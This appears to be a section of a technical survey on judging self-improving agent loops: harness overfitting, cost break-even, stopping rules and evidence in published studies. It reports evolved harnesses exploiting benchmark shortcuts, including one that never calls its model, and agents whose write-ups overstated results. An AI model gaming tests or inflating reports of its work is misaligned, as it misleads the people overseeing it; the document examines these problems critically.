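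To test whether an evolved harness helps on new tasks, one experiment used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose a version and 34 for the final test. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. But if two versions disagree on seven of the 34 tasks, or about 20%, a paired test would detect an improvement only if the evolved harness solved all seven. Averaging over two runs and three models makes the comparison more sensitive, but the experiment could still have missed a gain of several points.

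### Adapting the harness to long games

Wang and colleagues got much better results on games that gave the agents frequent feedback and left them plenty of room to improve. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar visual games, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. With up to 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games using sequential refinement with a fixed harness, and 77.5 using harness scaling. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Both gains are about 80%.

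The agents improved by writing notes and tools for themselves, such as a program that compares two screens. When they could change only their memory, the scores rose to 59.3 and 25.9, so the tools and stored skills accounted for much of the gain. On five EdgeBench games, with 12 hours for each, harness scaling beat sequential refinement by an average of 11%, or about 5 points.

These experiments adapted a harness to each game and reported the best score from the run. They are good evidence that editing a harness can help an agent with a long, unfamiliar task, but they did not test whether the edited harness would help with another task.

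### Harness-Delta Attribution

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide a loop's gain into three parts. Besides the starting and evolved harnesses, their method scores two modified ones. The scaled starting harness uses about as much computation per task as the evolved one, for example by making more attempts. The neutralised harness is the evolved one with any detected shortcuts turned off. With S for the score on the search set:

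O = S(evolved) − S(neutralised)

T = S(scaled start) − S(start)

G = S(neutralised) − S(scaled start)

O is the gain from detected overfitting, T is the gain from extra computation, and G is the remainder. They add up to the total gain, S(evolved) − S(start), so dividing each by that total gives its share. An AI agent searches the harness for shortcuts and sets up the comparisons. A person checks how the agent matched the computation and which shortcuts it turned off.

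For one small model, Qwen3-4B, evolving the harness raised the score on 48 SWE-bench tasks by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. The evolved harness warned the model about large patches, based on size limits taken from the search tasks, and turning off this rule lost three tasks. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls. To account for this, the starting harness was given three attempts per task instead of two, and it solved three more tasks. Overfitting therefore accounts for three of the 13 tasks (23%) and extra computation for another three (23%), leaving seven (54%). One or two lucky tasks could change these shares considerably, and Ding and colleagues' significance test covers only the total gain.

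Of the 25 combinations of benchmark, model and search framework analysed with this method, 21 had statistically significant gains. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain in those 21, and computation explained 14%. These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Thirteen of the 21 used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, or LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, and in those overfitting explained an average of 85% of the gain. In the five that used SWE-bench, overfitting explained an average of 5%, and 90% was explained by neither overfitting nor computation.

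LiveMath had an easy shortcut. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven, and this was always the right answer. All three search frameworks found the shortcut. The same option appeared in the test set, where one evolved harness correctly answered all 53 questions that included it but only 22 of the other 71. A held-out set from the same source as the search set can therefore reward the same shortcut.

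### The harness that never called its model

The most extreme case came from ALFWorld, where an agent must find, heat, clean or move objects. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the search raised success from 0% to 100% on the search games, while the harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503. The 503-line program never called Qwen. It recognised the wording of each task, looked up likely locations in a table of 47 objects, and followed fixed steps such as taking food to the microwave to heat it.

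The harness also solved 93.3% of the held-out games, because they used the same simulator and rules. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the harness, may already have known the benchmark well enough to write general instructions for it. Ding and colleagues attribute the entire gain to overfitting, which is reasonable if the aim is to make Qwen a better household agent. But the harness would be a cheap and effective solution for someone who only wanted a program to play these games, so whether the gain counts as overfitting depends on what users want the system to do.

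The remainder G is only an upper bound on improvement that would carry over to new tasks. It includes any shortcuts the audit missed or could not turn off without disabling useful code, as well as luck, because the search chose the highest-scoring version. For two other Qwen models on SWE-bench, the method found no overfitting and no extra computation, so the remainder was 100%, but both evolved harnesses did worse than the starting harness on held-out tasks.

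### A simple control for prompt optimizers

A prompt optimizer may analyse failures, combine prompts or train a model to write new ones, but it also generates many prompts and picks the best. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tests how much generating prompts and picking the best achieves alone. The control gives a language model a few random examples, has it write a prompt, scores that prompt on validation cases and keeps it if it beats the best so far. It doesn't analyse failures or edit earlier prompts.

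On six benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini, both this control and GEPA averaged 61.14%, compared with 50.20% for the original prompts. The control used an average of 1,761 rollouts (runs of the system or calls to the prompt writer) per benchmark, 55% fewer than GEPA's 3,936, and cost 32% less.

| Benchmark | Original | GEPA | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 36.10 | 65.00 | 59.00 |
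| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 64.21 | 59.52 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 48.13 | 49.83 | 51.53 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.81 | 90.10 | 94.09 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several sources) | 40.33 | 49.67 | 54.67 |

The averages tied because GEPA's clear wins on some benchmarks offset clear losses on others. GEPA did better on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, perhaps because reading failures helps it find which step of a long solution went wrong, though Chen did not test that explanation. With extra rollouts, the control came within 1.3 points of GEPA on HotpotQA. On LiveBench-Math, the extra rollouts raised the control's validation accuracy but lowered its test score, which is overtuning.

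The exact tie also depends on Chen's decision to extend the control's HoVer search. The control first scored only 45.67% with 620 rollouts, so Chen continued the search to 7,068 rollouts and reported the new score. With the original HoVer score, the control would average 59.6% with about 690 rollouts per benchmark. It would still achieve most of GEPA's gain with less than a fifth of the rollouts, but these are single runs, and small differences in average score could be due to chance.

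### When a better prompt cannot help

On some tasks, no prompt search can help much. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) distinguish failures where the model lacks the knowledge, runs out of room to answer, or misunderstands the instructions or required format. They argue that a better prompt can fix only the last kind. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, every method they tried scored close to the minimum.

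They also compared six approaches, including the original prompt, a hand-written prompt and GEPA, on 30 hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Each approach got only two or three right. The 95% Wilson interval for three correct answers out of 30 is 3% to 26%, so this test could have missed a large improvement. Better evidence comes from 190 graduate-level science questions, where five approaches scored between 85.3% and 86.8%. GEPA ran for 28 rounds on these questions without accepting a new prompt.

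A tie with one model may not hold for another. On a financial analysis task, GEPA gained almost nothing with Qwen3.8-Flash but raised gpt-6's score from 0.704 to 0.844. The new prompt included rules derived from the grader's feedback, and removing them lowered the score only to 0.809, so most of the gain came from clearer task instructions. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because Yang and Li also report a score of 0.891 for the new prompt.

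### Computing the break-even number of uses

Someone who has paid for a search might reply that repeated attempts cost extra on every task, while a better harness costs extra only once. This is a good argument if the improvement carries over to new tasks. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) gives the break-even number of uses for a one-time cost C that lowers the cost per use from c₀ to c₁:

N = C/(c₀ − c₁).

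Suppose one attempt with the original harness costs $0.50, so five attempts cost $2.50. If a $300 search produces a harness that does as well in one $0.60 attempt as the original does in five, it saves $1.90 per task, and the search pays for itself after about 158 tasks. If the new harness does no better than the original on new tasks, as in the held-out experiment on Terminal-Bench, the search never pays for itself, because one attempt with the original harness costs less.

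When the new version also changes the success rate, from p₀ to p₁, the calculation needs the value V of a solved task:

N = C/[V(p₁ − p₀) − (c₁ − c₀)].

If the denominator is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself. For example, suppose C is $300, V is $1 and the extra cost per use is $0.02. A gain of 4 percentage points breaks even after 300/0.02 = 15,000 uses, but a gain of 2 points never does. Since a small error in the measured gain can change the answer this much, an investigator should repeat the calculation with the lower end of the gain's confidence interval.

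Longer prompts are a common source of extra cost. In Chen's study, GEPA's HotpotQA prompt had 2,105 tokens, while the control's had 591. If the system sends the full prompt with each question, that adds about 1.5 billion tokens over a million questions. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) notes that caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of an unchanged prompt, can reduce the price of those tokens to a tenth.

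El and colleagues calculated when designed agents would produce correct answers more cheaply than existing ones. Setting the two costs per correct answer equal gives

N = C/(c₀p₁/p₀ − c₁),

so accuracy must rise by a larger factor than the cost per question. The designed agents broke even after about 15,000 questions on two of the four benchmarks and never on the others. On one of those others, a set of maths problems in several languages, accuracy had risen from 38.4% to as much as 53.5%, but the new agents cost too much to run. This measure treats a wrong answer as a wasted attempt, so it understates the benefit of accuracy where mistakes are expensive.

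*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that reusable gains are possible. The researchers had nine language models improve a harness using 160 validation tasks, then tested the results on 448 others. All nine improved the score, by 6.2 to 16.6 points. Most of the gain came from web-search tasks, where the starting harness had only a command-line tool and the models added search tools. Repeated attempts with the starting harness would not have supplied those tools, though the study did not test this. Human-designed harnesses scored slightly higher overall than the best evolved one. Gains on ordinary tasks may also be smaller, because the researchers selected tasks that were sensitive to the harness.

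The cost of the model that edited the harness ranged from under $1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose edits gained 9.4 points, to over $500 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose edits gained 16.6. If each point means one more solved task in 100, a solved task is worth $1, and both harnesses cost the same to run, GPT-5.6 Sol's extra 7.2 points would pay for the more expensive search after about 7,000 tasks (500/0.072). These prices exclude the cost of evaluating the harness, which could take up to 4,480 agent runs over 20 rounds, so a full break-even calculation has to include those runs in C.

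## Deciding whether to continue, revert or stop

The diagnostics in the earlier sections can disagree, but someone still has to decide whether to continue the loop and which version users should get. In the invented example below, the search score rose, the held-out score barely moved, and performance on a third set of cases got worse.

### A worked case

A loop edits the prompt of an agent that answers customers' requests. In each of 200 rounds, it scores the current prompt and one candidate on the same 100 search cases and keeps the candidate if its score is higher. At the end, the operator chooses the version with the highest search score.

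| Measure | Starting version | Chosen version |
|---|---|---|
| Search score, 100 cases | 62% | 74% |
| Held-out score, 400 cases of the same kind | 61% | 63% |
| Unused test set, 100 requests about other products | 70% | 64% |
| Prompt length | 400 tokens | 2,900 tokens |

Luck could account for the whole 12-point gain from the search. At 62% accuracy on 100 cases, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the highest of 200 independent normal draws averages 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. If all 200 candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 13 points above its true accuracy on average. But the candidates are tested on the same cases, so their errors are partly shared. If half the variance is common to all of them, the expected excess falls to 9 points, which leaves about 3 points of the gain unexplained.

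The 30 changes the loop kept are not evidence of progress. Eight of them switched one instruction back and forth between two versions and left it as it began. If every candidate had been as good as the incumbent and the two disagreed on 20% of cases, the loop would have kept about 80 by chance. It kept only 30, so many candidates were probably worse than the incumbent. Luck remains almost as strong an explanation, because the best of just 100 equally good candidates would still look 12 points better than it was.

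The held-out gain is eight cases out of 400, or 2 points. If the two versions disagree on 80 cases, the new prompt did better on 44 and worse on 36, and the paired standard error is 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the gain then runs from −2.4 to 6.4 points, so the new prompt could be slightly worse or noticeably better.

The six-point fall is also uncertain. The two versions disagreed on 20 of the 100 cases, and the new version won 7 of those and lost 13. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much 26% of the time. Rerunning the same 100 requests would reduce the noise from answer sampling, but the result could still depend on which requests were in the set. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the test needs about 450 new requests about the other products, each answered by both versions. A difference of more than about 4 points would then be clear evidence. The test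 takes 900 agent runs, compared with the 40,000 the loop used.

Both results could be real, because the new prompt may suit the products in the search set but not the others. A 2-point gain on one kind of request and a 6-point loss on the other cancel out when the second kind makes up a quarter of all requests.

The verdict is unproductive churn, with possible hidden drift. The operator should return users to the starting prompt, pause the loop, save every version and run the 900-run test. Reverting could lose a real gain of a few points, but there is no evidence yet to establish that gain, and the revised prompt does add 2,500 tokens to each call.

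If the test confirms the fall, the operator can score the 30 kept versions on some of the new requests to find the edit that caused it. The operator should then add requests of this kind to the search set before restarting the loop. If the test finds no fall, the operator still has to decide whether the possible 2-point gain justifies the longer prompt. Confirming a gain that small would take about 4,000 cases.

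### Six possible actions

| Action | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Gains still appear on fresh cases | Another 40,000 runs for 200 more rounds in this case |
| Gather more evidence | A result could change the decision and is still within the noise | 900 runs here |
| Revert | A change did harm, or costs more without a proven gain | Any real gain that the tests missed |
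| Change the proposer | Good tests find hardly any useful candidates | New proposals, and a comparison with the old proposer |
| Widen the tests | Quality may be falling on cases that the search set lacks | Collecting and grading cases, and slower rounds |
| Stop | The likely remaining gain is worth less than the search | Gains that a longer search would have found |

These actions can be combined, as in the worked case. A revert should restore everything the edits changed, including memory and tools, but keep the record of what the loop tried.

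A change to the proposer needs its own test. When a loop edits both the system and its proposer, gains may shrink because the proposer got worse or because the system has less room to improve. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) proves that no one can tell these explanations apart from the run's history alone if each state of the system occurred with only one proposer. The paper recommends a swap test, which gives the old and new proposers the same starting version of the system and the same budget, then compares their results. In MetaRSI, a system the paper cites, the updated proposer added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Without the swap test, all 7.2 points might have seemed to come from the update.

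### Stopping when the remaining gain is too small to measure

Many searches stop after a fixed number of rounds without a new best score. *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Makarova, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead compares the possible remaining gain to the error in the score.

Their argument works with errors, so lower is better. Let r be the difference between the validation error of the best configuration found and the lowest validation error that any configuration could reach. Let ε be the largest difference between validation error and true error. Then

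true error of the chosen configuration − lowest possible true error ≤ r + 2ε.

ε counts twice because validation may overestimate the chosen configuration and underestimate the truly best one. Once r is smaller than ε, further search removes only the smaller part of the possible loss.

Neither quantity is known, so the rule estimates both:

1. Take the Bayesian optimization model's predicted error and range of uncertainty for every configuration, including untried ones.
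2. Take the lowest upper limit among the configurations tried, and subtract the lowest lower limit among all possible configurations. This is an upper bound on r.
3. Estimate the variance of the chosen configuration's cross-validation score. With ten folds, it is about 0.21s², where s is the standard deviation of the ten fold scores.
4. Stop when the bound is below the square root of that variance.

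Suppose the lowest upper limit is an error of 0.152, the lowest lower limit is 0.141, and s is 0.03. Further search can reduce the error by at most 0.011. This is less than the error of the estimate, √0.21 × 0.03 = 0.014, so the search stops.

Makarova and colleagues tested the rule on 19 small datasets with two learning algorithms and up to 200 rounds. In the table, the lost improvement is the average percentage by which the full search's test error was lower than the stopped search's.

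| Stopping rule | Time saved, random forest | Time saved, XGBoost | Lost improvement, random forest | Lost improvement, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds without a new best | 84% | 84% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 30 rounds without a new best | 69% | 67% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 50 rounds without a new best | 50% | 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Makarova and colleagues | 32% | 14% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, with variance 0.5s² | 58% | 22% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

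The rule lost little mainly because it stopped late. On random forests, its looser version did only slightly better than waiting for 50 flat rounds. Its advantage is that it adapts to the problem, stopping early on some and rarely on others. The bound on r can also be wrong. In a separate experiment with a fixed tolerance of 0.01, 41 of 200 searches stopped when they could still have improved by more than that.

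Stopping a search early can also produce a lower test error than running it in full, as Makarova and colleagues found in some cases. This fits Schneider and colleagues' finding that early stopping made overtuning less severe.

A loop that edits prompts or code can't apply the rule directly, because it has no model of all the versions it might write. It can still compare the expected gain from an edit with the standard error of its score. In the worked case, the paired standard error on the search set is about 4.5 points, so the loop can't reliably detect a gain of 1 or 2 points. That is a reason to stop using those 100 cases to choose versions. The search can continue with a larger set if small gains are valuable enough to justify more cases.

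### Plateaus and worse versions that lead to later gains

The main argument against stopping early is that an improvement may need several steps, some of which don't help on their own. A new search tool may be useless to a coding agent until a second edit adds guidance on when to use it. A loop that discards every version that doesn't bring an immediate gain would remove the tool before making the second edit.

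*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of coding agents. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from the archive, and that agent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. If the chance were exactly proportional to score and inversely proportional to the number of children, an agent scoring 30% with one child would be three times as likely to be picked as one scoring 40% with four.

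The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system also beat a version without an archive, which always built on its most recent agent and so could not return to a better one after a bad edit. The comparison therefore supports keeping old versions, but it can't establish how much of the benefit came from building on weaker agents.

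The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system, judges an agent partly by its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, it pools the results of the agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its four children solve 9 each, while agent B solves 10 and its four children solve 13 each. A has the higher individual score, but its clade solved 48 of 100 tasks, compared with 62 for B's clade.

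The system then uses Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade and develops the one with the highest draw. With a uniform prior, it would choose B over A about 98% of the time. With less data, it would choose A more often. A theorem states that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. But a new agent has no descendants, so the measure initially depends on that agent's own score. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) builds on this work by also comparing how different agents approached the same task.

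Organon (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for better programs and can revise its own search method, tools and memory during a run. Each of its 21 runs had up to 100 attempts. In seven runs, no attempt beat the starting program until Organon had revised itself. In 14, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the first revision.

These figures are weaker evidence for self-modification than they seem. The first revision came after a median of only four attempts, so most of the improvement would probably have come later anyway. If each attempt had a constant 25% chance of beating the starting program, the first four would all fail in about seven of 21 runs (32%). Ahmed and colleagues did not repeat runs or remove individual revisions, so they can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of trying for longer.

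Individual runs give better examples of why early stopping can be a mistake:

- In a circle-packing run, the score stayed flat for 17 attempts. Organon found that its programs could not reliably reproduce their best result because they depended on running time. It stored the best arrangement as data, and the score rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353. Two competing systems still finished slightly higher.
- In another run, a faulty rule kept the five weakest candidates instead of the strongest. Correcting it brought back a discarded candidate, and the final winner descended from that candidate.

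Organon also withdrew some of its own revisions on 12 tasks. In one case, it stopped sending work to a second model after ten candidates had produced no improvement and taken more than twice as long to generate. It can undo a revision without losing the candidates and results gathered under it.

On ten algorithm-design tasks, Organon's average score on private test cases was 20.5% above that of the best competing system, with the same main model and the same maximum number of candidates. Ahmed and colleagues did not match the number of tokens the systems used, and the comparison can't show which parts of Organon were responsible for the higher score.

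A short plateau is a poor reason to stop. If each proposal has an independent chance p of producing a gain that the tests would detect, the chance of m flat rounds in a row is (1 − p)^m. After 17 flat rounds, the 95% upper limit for p is 16%. After 100, it is 3%. An operator can use this to set a limit in advance, such as 100 flat rounds if a success rate below 3% would not justify continuing.

A system can explore from a weaker version without giving that version to users. In the worked case, users can go back to the starting prompt while the chosen version stays in the archive as a possible parent. Generating ten new proposals from each of the two and scoring every proposal on 100 fresh cases would take 2,000 runs and could reveal a large difference in their potential as parents.

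### Automatic detectors of stuck agents

Repeated errors don't reliably show that an agent is stuck, because successful agents repeat errors too. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined a coding agent's work on 60 tasks from SWE-bench. The same error recurred in 45 runs, including 36 of the 50 that succeeded. An alarm based on repetition alone would have caught nine of the ten failures, but only 20% of its alarms would have been correct.

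A time limit has similar problems. On one software project, failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20. On another, the averages were 36 and 31, so a limit strict enough to catch failures would also have ended many successful runs.

Li and colleagues' detector combines several signals and responds gradually:

1. After each tool call, a simple program looks for repeated errors, frequent errors or an unusually long run. It judges length against earlier successful runs on the same project.
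2. If it finds one of these signs, a language model reads a summary of recent actions and judges whether the agent is stuck or still making progress.
3. If the model is confident that the agent is stuck, the detector first asks the agent to try something different.
4. If the pattern returns and the model reaches the same judgement, the detector ends the run. A very long run also ends if it shows repeated errors, frequent errors and repeated edits all at once.

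Used alone, the detector lowered costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. The share of tasks solved rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet and fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus. With three runs per setting, these results are good evidence of a small saving but not of a consistent effect on success.

The detector monitors an agent working on one task, but a modification loop needs different signals, such as repeated versions or a flat held-out score. The gradual response would also suit a loop, since a false alarm would then lead to one change of approach instead of ending the whole run. Agents don't yet reliably notice dead ends themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports on agents given six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on two unpublished research questions, and lists "ineffective backtracking from dead ends" among five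 recurring failures.

### A robot that improved for 123 rounds without succeeding

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) gives the clearest published example of a loop that kept accepting changes without making progress on its target. Coding agents wrote and revised the skills of a simulated kitchen robot, and each change had to pass tests in the simulator. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. Over 123 rounds, the agents made 847 proposals and the loop accepted 57 changes, but the robot failed all 486 attempts at the fridge task.

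Some of the changes did work. The condiments were out of view at the start, and by round 16 the agents had given the robot a working skill for looking around. But success required about 15 steps in a row. If a change raises the success rate of step j by Δpⱼ, overall success rises by

ΔS = (chance of reaching step j) × Δpⱼ × (chance of completing all later steps).

In the later part of the run, 57% of attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step, and only 2.7% got past the fourth. Raising the success rate of the fifth step by 30 points would therefore have added at most 0.8 points to overall success, even if every later step had been perfect. The tests also had little data on later steps, because the robot rarely reached them. A better grasping skill won its tests in round 118, but the next 60 attempts at the three kitchen tasks all failed.

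Wang describes several other problems with the tests and the loop's memory:

- The loop accepted 22 changes that had neither won nor lost a single comparison on new scenes. The robot already succeeded on those scenes, so the test required no improvement.
- For much of the run, the test counted any target within 0.85 metres of the arm's base as reachable. The robot learned to park almost exactly at that distance, where its grasps then failed.
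- The system recorded requests for new models as failed attempts, although nobody had acted on them. The agents then stopped asking.
- The same starting scenes came up every round, and from round 90 to round 102 the results on two of the tasks were identical.

More rounds of the same kind were unlikely to help. The robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't identify the top one, and the agents tried to compensate with code that grew to about 3,000 lines. A vision-language model picked out the right shelf in all four images Wang tried, but the agents considered using one only after a person suggested it. Even then, the robot's skills never called the models the agents installed. The useful action was to widen what the loop could change, and to test later steps by starting the robot partway through the task.

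The study was a single run without a control, and people made 113 repairs to the tests and other supporting software during the run, so it can't measure how much each problem mattered. But it supports Wang's conclusion that "the number of accepted changes measures activity, not progress".

*JustRUA* (2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern. An agent wrote extra operations for a robot over five rounds. Afterwards, the score on the practised tasks was 36.4, compared with 35.4 during the loop, and the score on the evaluation set did not improve.

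### Published claims and agents' own reports

An operator might continue a flat run because published systems have reportedly improved over many rounds. Chen and colleagues examined how well such claims are supported by coding 114 studies available by October 2026. The table covers the 90 studies that described their own system as recursively self-improving.

| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
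| Evaluation beyond the tasks used for development | 81 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in any choice | 54 (60%) |
| Comparison with another method at the same budget | 33 (37%) |
| Two or more full runs of the loop, each evaluated outside development | 20 (22%) |
| A control with shuffled feedback, random acceptance or similar | 17 (19%) |

Only four of the 26 studies that claimed to have improved the proposer ran a swap test with identical starting points and a stated equal budget.

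The 60% figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and a person independently coded a random sample. When the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the 22 self-described self-improving systems in the checked sample, 45% used fully separate tasks and 14% evaluated repeated runs. A single successful run is weak evidence that another loop will improve if it continues, though a missing control doesn't make a claim false.

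Agents' accounts of their own work need the same checks. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers that the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated the results.

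An agent's explanation can still be useful. In the robotics study, agents that declined to change a skill often pointed to a real fault in the tests. An operator can check such an explanation, for instance by reproducing the fault.

A summary can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. In the worked case, an agent could truthfully report that 30 accepted changes had raised accuracy from 62% to 74%. A script that the loop can't edit should therefore generate the progress report from the log. The report should include the number of proposals, the held-out result with its interval, the results on other test sets and the change in cost per task.
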